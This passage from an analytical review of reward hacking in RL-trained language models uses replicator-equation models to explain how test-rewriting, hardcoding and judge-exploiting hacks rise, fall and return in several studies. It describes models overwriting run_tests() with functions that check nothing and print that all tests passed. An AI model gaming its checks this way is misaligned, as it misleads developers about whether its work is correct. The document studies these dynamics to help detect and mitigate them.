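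Fixed rewards cannot explain every run. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in the pretraining data, the starting shares were similar and TinyGSM solutions were still more accurate, but OpenMathInstruct1 became the dominant format and overall accuracy fell. If rewards are fixed and gradients are exact, the average reward cannot fall under either the replicator equation or plain policy gradient. So either the accuracy within each format changed, or the actual updates departed from the exact gradient.

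Model size also affected which format won. In a one-billion-parameter model pretrained on all three sets, prose solutions took over, although they were initially the rarest and less accurate than TinyGSM solutions. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger model had more capacity to solve problems in prose. If its prose solutions improved faster during training, the initial accuracies were a poor guide to the rewards that determined which format won.

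## Test rewriting that declined and then returned

Under the replicator equation with fixed rewards, a behavior that starts to lose share never regains it. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, report an apparent exception. In their training runs, two language models often rewrote their tests at first, then mostly stopped, and later resumed until most of their outputs rewrote the tests.

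### The three phases

Wu and Tang used GRPO to train Phi-4-mini-instruct (about 4 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (about 3 billion) on programming problems from LeetCode, a practice site for coding interviews. They ran each model with five random seeds. Code received a reward of 0.5 for compiling and 3 more for passing the tests.

They adapted the environment from *Steering RL Training*, an earlier study of the same loophole in another model. The prompt mentions that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution, but does not show the function. If the model defines its own run_tests() in its answer, that definition overwrites the original, and the solution only has to pass the model's own tests.

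From step 0 to about step 10, both models often wrote their own test function but gained nothing from it, because their solutions failed the new tests. From about step 10 to step 25, they mostly submitted ordinary solutions. From about step 25, they rewrote the tests again, now in a form that worked.

In one sample from step 5, Phi-4-mini was asked to write code that decides whether two strings are exactly one edit apart. One of its tests expected "no" for "abc" and "abdc", although inserting a "d" turns the first into the second, so a correct solution would fail this test. On another problem at the same step, Llama's tests contained the right answers but its solution was wrong. Both outputs earned 0.5. By step 100, both models were writing test functions that checked nothing and printed that all tests had passed, which earned 3.5.

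After training, Phi-4-mini hacked in 99.9% of its outputs and Llama in 78.9%, and they solved only 1.2% and 1.9% of LeetCode test problems. Wu and Tang also trained both models without write access to the test function. These versions solved 15.2% and 6.8% of the problems, and they hacked in only 2.5% and 1.9% of outputs when given write access afterwards. The final takeover therefore depended on rewriting being rewarded. (The paper's mitigation method, which lowers the advantage of outputs whose internal activations resemble shortcut-taking, cut the hacking rates to 24.9% and 15.1%.)

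### Two experiments on the cause

Wu and Tang suspected that the models returned to rewriting because honest solutions earned too little reward. In one experiment, they trained on easier problems. Phi-4-mini stayed honest for the rest of the run, but Llama still returned to hacking. In the other, they capped the number of correct rollouts that counted toward the reward. Lowering the cap from 50 to 10 made the return to rewriting happen earlier. They conclude that how scarce honest reward is determines when the third phase begins.

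### Two behaviors under one label

Wu and Tang do not use the replicator equation, so this interpretation is ours. Of the three behaviors in the outputs, failed rewriting earns a reward of about 0.5, honest solving earns more on average because some solutions pass, and working rewriting earns 3.5. Honest solving is therefore the intermediate behavior, and it rises and falls as the mild hack does in the worked example.

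The label "hacking" covers both failed and working rewriting, so its share is everything except honest solving. That share falls as honest solving rises and returns as honest solving declines. This can happen even if failed rewriting only shrinks and working rewriting only grows.

We can illustrate this with Phi-4-mini's approximate rewards. If honest solutions pass 15.2% of the time, as they did after training without write access, they earn 0.5 + 3 × 0.152, or about 0.96, on average. If failed rewriting starts out twice as common as honest solving, we can choose the learning speed and the starting share of working rewriting so that honest solving overtakes failed rewriting at step 10 and working rewriting overtakes honest solving at step 25. The shares in the table are calculated from the replicator equation, not measured.

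| Step | Failed rewriting | Honest solving | Working rewriting | All rewriting | Average reward of all rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.7% | 33.3% | 0.002% | 66.7% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 49.9% | 49.9% | 0.15% | 50.1% | 0.51 |
| 19 (honest solving peaks) | 33% | 61% | 6% | 39% | 0.96 |
| 25 | 15% | 42.5% | 42.5% | 57.5% | 2.72 |
| 30 | 3% | 12% | 85% | 88% | 3.40 |

The total share of rewriting stops falling at about step 19, when failed rewrites still outnumber working ones by more than five to one. A developer who tracked only this total would have seen improvement for those 19 steps, while working rewrites grew about 3,000-fold.

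The same reasoning applies to any label that covers several behaviors. Let L be the label's total share and r_L the average reward of the outputs it covers. Under the replicator equation with fixed rewards,

dL/dt = L (r_L − r̄),

dr_L/dt = variance of reward within the label.

The mean reward r̄ rises at a rate equal to the overall variance of reward, so a shrinking label can start to grow again only if reward varies more within the label than across all outputs. If everything under the label earns the same reward, its variance is zero and it cannot recover. In Wu and Tang's runs, the label covers both the lowest and the highest rewards, so recovery is possible. With only these three behaviors, the label can recover only once, because honest solving peaks only once. A second dip in hacking would mean that the rewards had changed, that the training algorithm departed from the replicator equation,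 or that there were more than three behaviors.

### How other studies label rewriting

*Steering RL Training* uses three checks to tell failed test rewriting from successful rewriting: whether the code passes the true tests, whether the answer defines run_tests(), and, if so, whether the code passes the answer's own version. An output counts as reward hacking only if it passes its own tests and fails the true ones, so the two outputs from step 5 are attempts rather than hacks.

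*SimHack* uses a broader label. It counts an output as a hack if its test function is harmful, meaning that the function accepts a placeholder solution, rejects a known correct solution, or is strictly weaker than the true tests. Both step-5 outputs would count, because Phi-4-mini's tests reject correct solutions and Llama's cover only three cases, while the true tests typically cover dozens.

A broad label can also weaken the link between early and later hacking. *SimHack* cites Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) for evidence that a hack's initial frequency helps predict its onset, but found that models with a higher initial hacking rate sometimes reached onset later. One possible reason is that the initial rate includes failed rewrites. If a model often writes tests that its own code fails, those outputs raise its initial rate but do not help it reach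 onset sooner.

Failed rewriting may not be an attempt to cheat. The prompt names a test function without showing it, so a model might write the function because it seems to be missing. *Steering RL Training* argues against this explanation for Qwen3-4B because the model rewrote its tests, or tried to, in only 0.09% of outputs before training. That argument does not apply to Phi-4-mini and Llama, which often wrote a test function from the start.

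Failed rewriting was almost absent at the start of the Qwen runs. Qwen3-4B began to hack after about 80 to 100 steps, and attempts rose together with successful hacks. When there is hardly any failed rewriting to displace, the three-behavior model reduces to the two-behavior case, and hacking rises without an earlier dip. Some of the learned rewrites returned immediately or printed values without checking them, and others checked only the easy examples from the problem statement. Rewrites that check the easy examples still fail if the code gets those examples wrong, so rewriting can itself include behaviors with different rewards.

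Late in training, outputs that combined correct code with a rewritten test function declined in some runs while pure hacks increased. If the rewritten function always reports success, both kinds of output earn the same reward, so only amplification under plain softmax policy gradient would change their ratio, in favor of the more common kind. On the evaluation problems, 79% of outputs were pure hacks and 14% combined correct code with a rewritten test, so amplification would favor pure hacks, consistent with the observed change.

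### Why capping correct answers brings hacking forward

If some correct solutions no longer count, honest solving earns less on average, so working rewriting gains on it faster, but this effect is small under the replicator equation. In a batch of 256 honest outputs from Phi-4-mini, about 39 are correct. If only 10 of those count, the average honest reward drops from 0.96 to 0.62. Working rewriting's lead then grows from 2.54 to 2.88, which would move the takeover from step 25 to about step 22.

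GRPO's division by the standard deviation can have a larger effect. Suppose a group of 16 outputs contains one working rewrite, some correct solutions that earn the same 3.5, and failures that earn 0.5. If m outputs succeed in total, each success gets an advantage of

√((16 − m)/m).

A working rewrite has an advantage of 3.9 when it is the only success, but 1.7 when there are also three correct solutions. If a cap removes the reward from two of those three, the rewrite's advantage rises to 2.6, about 50% more. Correct solutions therefore lower the advantage of working rewrites even when both earn the same reward, because each additional success makes the others less unusual.

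*Kevin* (2025) reports the same mechanism in models trained to write fast programs for graphics processors. In early experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, many outputs copied or called the reference program. The paper's explanation is that the model could rarely write a correct program of its own, so the hacks were probably the only outputs with a positive reward, and normalization reinforced them disproportionately. The developers switched to a 32-billion-parameter model to prevent this. Stronger models still sometimes optimized only the simple operations and left the important ones unchanged. *SimHack* offers a similar explanation for why hacking started earlier when training moved from easy to hard problems: correct solutions are rarer on hard problems, so they compete less with hacks.

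The three-behavior model thus predicts the direction of the cap result, and normalization could make the effect substantial. But the cap result does not show that scarcity is necessary for the return. In the model, working rewriting has an advantage as long as honest solutions sometimes fail, so more honest reward slows the takeover but does not prevent it.

### Whether easier problems prevent hacking or delay it

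Phi-4-mini's honesty on easier problems could therefore be temporary. If honest solutions pass with probability p, successful test rewriting earns 3(1 − p) more reward on average, so easier problems reduce its advantage without eliminating it. Llama's return to rewriting is consistent with this. After training without write access, Llama solved fewer than half as many problems as Phi-4-mini, so rewriting probably had a larger advantage for Llama even on the easier problems.

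In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested the effect of difficulty more thoroughly. They trained Qwen3-4B with the same loophole and rewards, using ten seeds for each setting. Before training, the model solved 20% of the problems in their hard set and 49% in their easy set. Without monitoring, all runs on the hard set eventually hacked more often than they solved problems correctly, while only 60% of runs on the easy set did. Hacking also started about 70 steps later on average on the easy set.

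Fixed rewards can roughly account for this delay. The initial pass rates give rewriting a lead of 2.4 on the hard set and 1.53 on the easy set, so under the replicator equation rewriting should need about 1.57 times as many steps to take over on the easy set. If it needs 80 to 100 steps on the hard set, as in *Steering RL Training*, it should need about 125 to 157 on the easy set, a delay of 45 to 57 steps.

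Replicator models cannot account for the runs in which the model did not start hacking. Wong and colleagues extended the easy-set runs from 400 to 800 steps and found only minor differences in hacking. The replicator equation predicts that the hack would have taken over in every run by step 800.

A departure from the replicator equation could explain why the extra steps had so little effect. Under plain softmax policy gradient, the hack's share can shrink while honest solving gains share, as in Geodesic's toy model, and the hack may then become too rare to appear in the samples. On the easy set, about 7 of the other 15 outputs in a group would be correct at first, so a working rewrite would get an advantage of only about 1.0. Wong and colleagues also used a KL penalty, which can stop a takeover partway. If honest solutions improved during training, rewriting's lead would shrink further. Any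 of these could also have kept Phi-4-mini honest, so a somewhat longer run might not show whether its honesty was temporary.

### Did the honest phase teach the models what passes?

Wu and Tang explain the working rewrites differently. In their view, the models learned during the honest phase what passes, then used this knowledge when they returned to rewriting. If so, working rewriting would be largely a product of training rather than a rare behavior present from the start. The cap results also fit this account, because a model that has learned how to pass dishonestly has more reason to do so when honest solutions earn little.

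*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) concludes that training on an exploitable reward strengthens a model's internal grasp of that reward before hacking becomes visible. This gives Wu and Tang's account some independent support, but it does not show that the honest phase in particular taught Phi-4-mini and Llama to write empty test functions. An ordinary solution contains no test function, so its reward gives no direct information about which rewrites work. The failed rewrites in the first ten steps, and any rare successes, would be more informative.

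The timing also points to learning as a possible explanation. To match the three phases in the table, working rewrites must start at about one in 47,000 outputs. If each step used 256 outputs, as in *Steering RL Training*, the first 25 steps would produce only 6,400. Most runs would then contain no working rewrite by step 25 unless training on other outputs had made one more likely. Separate behaviors with fixed rewards would therefore not reliably produce a return at that time.

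Plain softmax policy gradient slows the growth of rare behaviors, so working rewriting can start out much more common and still leave time for an honest phase. With the same rewards and the same two-to-one ratio of failed rewriting to honest solving, plain softmax policy gradient matches the two takeover times if working rewriting starts at about 3.5% of outputs. That would be about nine outputs in every batch of 256, enough for training to reinforce them from the first step.

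Measuring the starting share would therefore help decide between the accounts. *SimHack* sampled 1,024 outputs for each of 992 problems before training Qwen3-4B, about a million in total. A sample of that size from Phi-4-mini would contain roughly 35,000 working rewrites if their share were 3.5%, and about 21 if it were one in 47,000. To find them, a researcher could run each rewritten test function on a placeholder solution and see whether it reports success. If the share were a few percent, competition alone could explain the return. If a million outputs contained none, the models would almost certainly have acquired the behavior during training.

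Researchers could test the honest phase by training a model without write access for 15 steps and sampling it with write access before and after. Rewriting would earn nothing extra during those steps, so if working rewrites still became much more common relative to honest solutions, honest training would have taught the model something about how to hack. Wu and Tang's models that trained without write access hacked in 2.5% and 1.9% of outputs once they had it. Those rates could reflect such learning or the models' initial behavior, depending on how common working rewrites were at step 0.

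## A behavior-share simulator and a dataset of 325 training runs

Wu and Tang's experiments show how hacking rates changed over training, but not how the outcomes at one training step change the share of each behavior at the next. *SimHack* estimates that effect from small sets of runs, drawn from a dataset of 325. Because it treats training as a change in the shares of three behaviors, it is the closest study here to a population model fitted to real reward hacking.

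### The runs and the labels

The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters using GRPO, for about 75,000 steps in total. They recorded the text, reward and label of more than 19.3 million outputs. The runs cover 33 recipes, which differ in model size, learning rate, prompt order, number of outputs per prompt and similar settings.

In 305 of the runs, the model can define the function that tests its own code, as in Wu and Tang's experiments. In the other 20, the problem statement shows a few example cases, and code that passes these earns full reward even if it fails other cases. Each output is labeled correct, hacking or other, and "other" includes ordinary failures.

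### One step of the simulator

The simulator tracks the shares of the three behaviors separately for each training prompt. It starts from the shares measured before training and repeats the following steps.

1. It takes the prompts that the recipe schedules next and draws a label for each output at random from the prompt's current shares.
2. It scores each output against the others for the same prompt, as GRPO does.
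3. It combines the scores of the correct and hacking outputs into two numbers, A and b, for each behavior on each prompt, including prompts outside the current batch.
4. It uses A and b to update the log-odds, and converts these back into shares.

Let Δ be the change since the start of training in a behavior's log-odds against "other". Apart from some smoothing over recent steps, the update is

Δ_new = Δ + ρ (A Δ + b),

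where ρ depends on the learning rate. Each pair of prompt and behavior has learned vectors that determine how strongly it influences other pairs and how strongly they influence it. The researchers chose these vectors to make the predicted shares match the observed ones step by step.

Under the replicator equation with fixed rewards, a behavior's log-odds against "other" change at a constant rate equal to the difference between the two rewards. The simulator's log-odds also change at a constant rate if A is zero and b is constant. But b depends on the sampled outputs, so a behavior that rarely appears in them rarely contributes to b. While a hack is rare, its average contribution to b is proportional to its share, as in plain softmax policy gradient. Sampling also makes simulated runs of the same recipe differ.

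The multiplicative term A has no counterpart in the replicator equation. If A always equals −c, each step removes a fixed fraction of the accumulated change, and the update takes the same form as the earlier formula for a KL penalty of strength c. If A is positive, each step increases the accumulated change in proportion to its current size, which accelerates a takeover. A depends on the batch, so it can be negative at some steps and positive at others in the same run.

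The links between prompts let a hack that succeeds on one problem become more common on others. The replicator equation with a single set of shares assumes the extreme case, in which a change on one prompt applies equally to all. The smoothing works like momentum, so shares keep moving for a few steps after the push behind them stops. *SimHack* reports no tests with any of these terms removed, so the simulator's accuracy does not show which of them matter.

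### Hacks that outgrow equally rewarded correct answers

Hacking came to dominate many runs, even though a correct program and a successful hack both earn a reward of 3.5. If each label were a separate behavior with a fixed reward, the replicator equation would keep the ratio of their shares constant.

Moya and colleagues derive how this ratio changes under exact gradient ascent when a checker accepts both kinds of output and rejects the rest. Let z be the log-odds of hacks against correct answers, p the share of outputs that the checker accepts, and q the share of hacks among these. Let s_H, s_G and s_N be the gradients of the log-probabilities of hacks, correct answers and rejected outputs. Then

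dz/dt = p(1 − p) [ (s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q |s_H − s_G|² ].

The first term in the brackets is positive if the change that favors correct answers over rejected ones also favors hacks over correct answers. The second term is never negative and grows as hacks become more common.

Two special cases connect this formula to the simple models. If each of the three kinds of output has its own score, the bracket equals 2q − 1, so hacks gain on correct answers only when hacks are already more common. Barzdukas and colleagues proved this amplification for equally rewarded policies. However, a model can only choose to attempt a problem, not to solve it. If successful and failed attempts share one score, s_G equals s_N and the bracket becomes 2q, so hacks always gain. Honest work receives less reward on average than a reliable hack because some attempts fail, even though each correct answer is rewarded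 as much as a hack.

### Predictions for new recipes

For the main test, the researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of the 0.6B model, all with the same recipe. They then used it to predict onset, the first step at which at least half of the sampled outputs are hacks, for eight recipes with the 4B model. The only information they used from the 4B model was its behavior shares before training. They compared 100 simulated runs of each recipe with real ones.

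The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, and the rank correlation between predicted and observed onsets was 0.85. As a benchmark, the researchers used five real runs of each recipe to predict the onset in five others. These predictions were less accurate, with an average error of 23.5% and a rank correlation of 0.67, because onset varies so much between runs of the same recipe.

Both methods have an error of exactly zero on one recipe, which uses a lower learning rate. Runs that never reach onset are counted as reaching it at the last step, so most runs of this recipe probably never reached onset. Excluding this recipe, the average errors are 12.9% for the simulator and 26.9% for the real runs. The simulator was hardly better than the real runs at predicting the 20th percentile of onset, which matters more to a developer who wants to stop training before hacking takes over.

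The researchers also used the simulator to select four manually designed prompt orders by predicted onset, then trained models on them. Actual onset came 96.6% later on average than with four baseline orders, and accuracy without hacking, measured before onset, was 4.7% higher in relative terms. The baselines include an easy-first order, which reached onset earlier than many of the others, so the gain over a random order may be smaller.

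The result for the easy-first order conflicts with a replicator equation that has one set of shares for all prompts. Honest work succeeds most often on easy problems, so the hack's advantage is smallest there and starting with them should delay onset. The researchers measured onset from the current step's outputs alone, which may explain part of the conflict. An easy-first order puts the hard problems in later steps. If hacking is more common on these problems, its share can exceed one half in a batch while its average over all problems is still below one half. The same effect could also explain part of the gain from the selected orders.

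### Does a higher initial hacking rate bring onset forward?

*SimHack* found that a model with a higher initial hacking rate sometimes reached onset later. With two behaviors and a fixed reward advantage, the replicator equation always gives an earlier onset for a higher starting share. But the advantage depends on how often honest work succeeds. Suppose one model hacks in 0.1% of outputs and solves 10% of the problems, while another hacks in 1% and solves 50%. The hack's advantage is 2.7 for the first model and 1.5 for the second, so the first reaches onset at about 2.6 and the second at about 3.1, even though the second starts out hacking ten times as often. The finding is therefore consistent with the replicator equation, but it contradicts the assumption that models differ only in their starting shares.

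Other results do conflict with the equation, which includes neither chance nor sample size. Runs with the same model and recipe reached onset at different times, and sampling more outputs per prompt made onset earlier. *SimHack* explains the second result by the greater chance of finding a rare hack. GRPO's normalization also contributes, because as long as a hack is usually the only success in its group, the expected push toward it grows roughly with the square root of the group size.

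Prime Intellect had found that initial frequency was informative in a setting where little else varied. Its researchers trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model to write a story about an ancient forest, and secretly rewarded the use of a single word, which they varied between experiments. The table shows how many steps it took for half of the stories to contain the word, alongside three calculated values, each scaled to match the result for "forgotten". The GRPO column uses Rad and colleagues' formula for very large groups.

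| Rewarded word | Starting share | Observed steps | Replicator equation | GRPO, large groups | Plain policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 18 | 27 | 47 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 24 | 51 | 147 |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 | 26 | 63 | 220 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 | 29 | 87 | 420 |

Rarer words took longer, as all three rules predict. The replicator equation fits the two most common words in the table, but it predicts takeover much too early for the rest, and the GRPO calculation comes closer for those. However, the starting shares of the rare words are uncertain. All the reported shares match counts out of 640, and if 640 stories were sampled, "Tuesday" appeared in only one of them before training.

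The same study also shows that initial frequency alone does not determine onset. In another set of runs, the rewarded word was "silver" and the prompt listed formatting rules that earned a separate, visible reward. The word reached half of the outputs after 38 steps when the visible reward required following every rule, which the model almost never managed. It took 77 steps when the visible reward was the average score over seven rules, which the model could gradually improve. Prime Intellect and *SimHack* thus both find that the rest of the training setup can shift onset.

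Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) varied initial hacking directly in *Countdown-Code*. They fine-tuned three small models on 2,000 examples each, of which 5%, 10% or 20% demonstrated hacking, and then trained them with GRPO. Hacking rose latest when 5% of the examples demonstrated it. The amount of fine-tuning data was the same in each case, so this supports a causal effect of the starting share on when hacking rises.

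In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested starting share and reward together. They trained a model on mathematics problems with another language model as the judge. The judge accepted some worthless answers, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". Before training, they measured how often the model produced each of 14 such patterns and how often the judge accepted it. They multiplied the two rates to get each pattern's exposure.

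At least one pattern took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first to take hold was the pattern with the highest exposure, although it was the model's most frequent pattern in only 2 and the pattern the judge accepted most often in only 6. The step at which onset occurred, defined here as a lasting rise of five percentage points, was roughly inversely proportional to exposure, so a pattern with half the exposure took about twice as long. Plain softmax policy gradient predicts this relationship for rare behaviors, whereas the replicator equation predicts only a fixed delay for each halving of the starting share.

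### Incomplete solutions and hardcoding

In the 20 runs with visible examples, one exploit may have replaced another. The prompt asks for the most minimalist code and states that it should pass the examples shown. At first, most outputs that passed only the examples were incorrect implementations, such as algorithms that missed some cases. Clear hardcoding, where the code stores the example answers or checks for the example inputs, was much rarer, but *SimHack* reports that hardcoding eventually dominated training.

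Most of this change isn't visible in the labels. An output counts as a hack only if it passes every example and none of the remaining tests. An incomplete solution that passes some of the remaining tests counts as "other", as does code that earns no more than the reward for compiling. *SimHack* doesn't report separate shares over time for incomplete solutions and hardcoding, so we can't fit the replicator equation to them.

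Whether higher reward caused the replacement depends on how we define the behaviors. If "incomplete solution" means code that passes the examples, it earns 3.5, the same reward as successful hardcoding. Neither the replicator equation nor plain softmax policy gradient would then predict the rise of hardcoding. The replicator equation would keep the ratio of the two behaviors constant, and policy gradient would favor the incomplete solutions because they started out more common.

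If the behavior is instead defined as writing a quick, partial algorithm, it also includes the attempts that fail the examples. If half of the attempts fail, the behavior earns 2.0 on average, while hardcoding can earn 3.5 every time. Under this definition, partial algorithms can be an intermediate exploit that hardcoding displaces because it earns more reward.

Hardcoding may also have spread because it transfers better. Copying the examples works on any problem that shows them, whereas a partial algorithm for one problem seldom helps with another. *SimHack* ranked prompts by how much rewarding a hack on one increased hacking on the others. The top-ranked hack returns stored answers, such as 580986 for a five-by-five grid. But the third-ranked hack reverses some strings and joins them, so the ranking is not evidence about hardcoding alone.

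*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* reports a similar sequence in a 14-billion-parameter model rewarded using an incomplete set of tests. The researchers also ran a complete set. Early in training, most successful programs did well on both. Programs that passed the incomplete tests but only some of the complete ones then became more common, before outright exploits took over. All three categories include only programs that score at least 80% on the incomplete tests, so these shares also leave out the failed attempts that would show a difference in reward between strategies.

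A shift from apparent accidents to deliberate exploits can occur without reward. The research group EleutherAI fine-tuned a model on examples of exploits and looked for words such as "cheat" or "bypass" in its reasoning. Of the 56 exploits found at an early checkpoint, 62.5% came with no such words, compared with 16.7% of the 192 found at a later one. Imitation alone produced this change, so the order in which incomplete solutions and hardcoding appear is not enough to establish that reward caused that order.

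Researchers could test the role of reward by grouping all outputs, including failed ones, by strategy. Khalifa and colleagues did something close to this when they evaluated their models on other coding tasks. Their monitor read the code together with the visible and hidden tests, and they classed an algorithm with a missing boundary condition as a bug and a function that listed the test inputs as a hack. With such labels, *SimHack* could compare how often each strategy passes the examples on the same prompt. If hardcoding also replaced partial algorithms on prompts where both always pass, the change would have to come from something other than reward on those prompts, such as training on other prompts.

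### Separate counts for separate hacks

With a single hacking category, one hack can replace another without changing the measured share. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, for example, the researchers copied the model when hacking had reached about 40% and blocked two of its three known exploits in each copy. After 60 more steps, the exploit left open appeared in roughly 49% to 61% of outputs and accounted for 85–91% of all hacks. The total alone would have suggested that the patches did nothing. Because the patches changed the rewards, the result shows a switch between hacks but doesn't show that one hack displaces another when rewards stay fixed.

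The simulator accepts any number of categories, and *SimHack*'s data include the text of every output. The researchers could therefore label each kind of hack separately and refit the model without new training runs. They could then check whether each hack's share starts to fall when the average reward rises above that hack's reward, as the replicator equation predicts.

Lyu and colleagues counted their patterns separately and did observe such replacements. For four runs, they had fine-tuned the model to produce two patterns, one more common and the other more often accepted by the judge. The more common pattern took hold first in all four runs. In three of them, the other pattern took hold 10, 20 and 130 steps later and had replaced the first by step 300. The judge stayed the same throughout, and in the steps after the first pattern took hold and before the second did, it accepted the second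 more often.

Their explanation amounts to the replicator condition. A pattern gains share when the judge accepts it more often than the average output in its group. Early in training the average is low, so both patterns can gain. Once the first pattern fills most of the group, the average approaches that pattern's acceptance rate, and only a pattern with a higher rate can still grow. This is direct evidence of an intermediate hack losing to a better rewarded one, though the researchers planted both and designed the runs to predict which would take hold first.

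In the fourth run, the judge accepted the rarer pattern on 90% of the audit problems and the common one on 61%, but the common one remained more frequent. The rarer pattern had disappeared from the sampled outputs, so training could no longer reinforce it.

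## When behaviors improve with practice or lead to one another

In the replicator equation with fixed rewards, a behavior never gets better at earning reward, and it affects other behaviors only through the average reward. Both assumptions can fail in training. If practice raises a behavior's reward, its share can rise again after falling. If practice with a mild hack also makes a severe hack more likely, the mild hack can make the severe one emerge earlier instead of delaying it.

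### Skills that grow with use

When Barzdukas and colleagues trained their planted policies, the policies' shares changed but their accuracy hardly did. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) found in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* that reinforcement learning can also strengthen a weak ability. They pretrained a model on chains of simple symbol-rewriting steps, then rewarded it only for correct final answers. It learned to solve problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts. They also trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits. With 16 attempts, the trained model could find valid shortcuts that the original model rarely found with 1,024.

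*Physics of RL* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, combines this kind of learning with competition. It divides a model's outputs into two classes. In reward-seeking outputs, the model reasons about wanting to obtain reward and acts accordingly. The other outputs rely on what the post calls local skill, meaning habits that work in one training environment but may not transfer to others. Let p be the share of reward-seeking outputs, a their average reward and b the average reward of the rest. The overall average is

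r̄ = p a + (1 − p) b.

Each of the three quantities depends on an underlying score through a sigmoid, the S-shaped function that keeps it between 0 and 1. For example, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and a and b depend in the same way on scores x and y. Gradient ascent on r̄, with a separate learning speed α for each score, gives equations with the properties that the post describes:

dz/dt = α_z p (1 − p)(a − b)

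dx/dt = α_x p a (1 − a)

dy/dt = α_y (1 − p) b (1 − b).

Reward-seeking and local skill each improve faster the more often the model uses them, and both can eventually earn full reward. The post calls their learning speeds learnabilities. Reward-seeking spreads as long as it earns more than local skill.

In a single environment, reward-seeking can start out rare and still come to dominate in two ways. The first is a skill gap, where reward-seeking earns more from the start and local skill improves too slowly to catch up. The second is a learnability gap, where reward-seeking has no initial advantage but improves so fast with use that it soon earns more. If local skill catches up while reward-seeking is still rare, the model ends up earning high reward without reasoning about reward.

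Progress in one environment can carry over to others. If a fraction c of each gain transfers to every other environment, n identical environments behave like a single one with the learning speed multiplied by 1 + (n − 1)c. Adding environments therefore gives the largest speedup to the behaviors that transfer best. The post mainly covers the case where reward-seeking transfers well and local skill hardly transfers at all. The critical diversity is the number of environments needed for reward-seeking to win. It rises as the initial share of reward-seeking falls, and the relationship is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot.

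The equations above explain the straight line. While reward-seeking is rare, its share p grows at a rate proportional to p² times the transfer multiplier, and it must start growing quickly before local skill catches up. A starting share one-tenth as large therefore needs a multiplier ten times as large, or about ten times as many environments. If the share followed the replicator equation instead, each tenfold drop in the starting share would add only a fixed number of environments. So the scaling claim depends on rare behaviors growing slowly at first under plain softmax policy gradient.

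*Physics of RL* also simulates up to 10,000 environments that differ in difficulty and similarity, and finds the same qualitative pattern. The simulations run the equations, not language models, and assume that improving one skill never improves the other. A reader of the post noted that arithmetic also transfers well, though it isn't reward-seeking. By the same argument, diverse training would favor any general skill, including ones that developers want.

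The post proposes tests on small language models in which researchers set the skill gaps and starting shares. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) has since introduced a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Reward-seeking does not appear to grow in every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated an Apollo Research and OpenAI test for reward-seeking on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find an increase.

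### A hack that declines and then recovers

Even with only two behaviors, practice can make one behavior's share fall and then rise. Suppose that honest work on the route-planning task earns a constant average reward of 0.5. At first, the model tries to rewrite the test script in 40% of its outputs, but many of these attempts crash, so the hack earns only 0.3 on average. The hack's reward increases with use, at a rate of 0.05 times its share, up to a maximum of 1.0. The shares follow the replicator equation.

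Let w be the hack's share and D its reward minus the honest reward, so D starts at −0.2. The honest share changes at the proportional rate −wD, while D rises at the rate 0.05w. It follows that

10D² + ln(1 − w)

stays constant until the hack reaches its maximum reward, because the first term changes at the rate wD and the second at −wD. The starting value is 0.4 + ln(0.6), or about −0.11. The hack's share is lowest when D reaches zero, and at that point ln(1 − w) is −0.11, so w is 10.5%.

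| Time | Hack's share | Hack's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0.30 |
| 9.6 | 16% | 0.42 |
| 22.7 (lowest share) | 10.5% | 0.50 |
| 35.9 | 16% | 0.58 |
| 45.4 | 40% | 0.70 |
| 53.7 | 90% | 0.97 |

Over the first 22.7 units of time, a developer would see hacking fall by about three quarters. The model is meanwhile getting better at hacking, because it still practices the hack in at least a tenth of its outputs.

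The hack recovers only if its starting share is above about 33%. If it began at 30%, the constant would be 0.4 + ln(0.7), or about 0.04. Since ln(1 − w) is never positive, D² could never reach zero. The hack would die out with its reward at about 0.43, although with enough practice it could have earned 1.0. In Geodesic's toy model, where rewards are fixed, a low starting share can only delay the best-rewarded behavior.

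The same calculation applies when honest solutions are the behavior that needs practice. A hack that spreads early can permanently prevent the model from getting that practice. Temporarily blocking the hack could then change the final outcome, even if the developers later removed the block.

Practice is hard to distinguish from competition among variants of a behavior, because both can raise the behavior's average reward. For example, the average reward of test rewriting rises if working rewrites displace failed ones, as in the three-behavior account of Wu and Tang's runs. But when variants have fixed rewards, the best one eventually displaces the others, whereas if a skill improves only through use, a model can stop using it before it becomes good enough to be worth using.

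### When one hack leads to another

Practice with one behavior can also make a different one more likely. In the main worked example, honest work earns a reward of 0.3, copying answers earns 0.6, and rewriting the test script earns 1.0. Practice with one of the two hacks could make the other more likely because both involve the test files.

To add this effect, compare the severe hack with all other outputs together. Let v be the mild hack's share of these other outputs. Their average reward is 0.3 + 0.3v, so under the replicator equation the log-odds of the severe hack against everything else rise at the rate 0.7 − 0.3v. Now suppose that practice with the mild hack raises these log-odds by a further kv per unit of time. The total rate becomes

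0.7 + (k − 0.3) v.

The mild hack delays the severe one if k is below 0.3 and hastens it if k is above 0.3. This threshold is the amount by which the mild hack's reward exceeds the honest reward, because that difference determines how much the mild hack raises the average reward that the severe hack has to beat. An intermediate hack therefore hastens the next one only if it helps that hack more than it competes with it.

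The ratio of mild hacks to honest outputs still grows as before, so the equation has an exact solution. If O is the odds of the severe hack against everything else,

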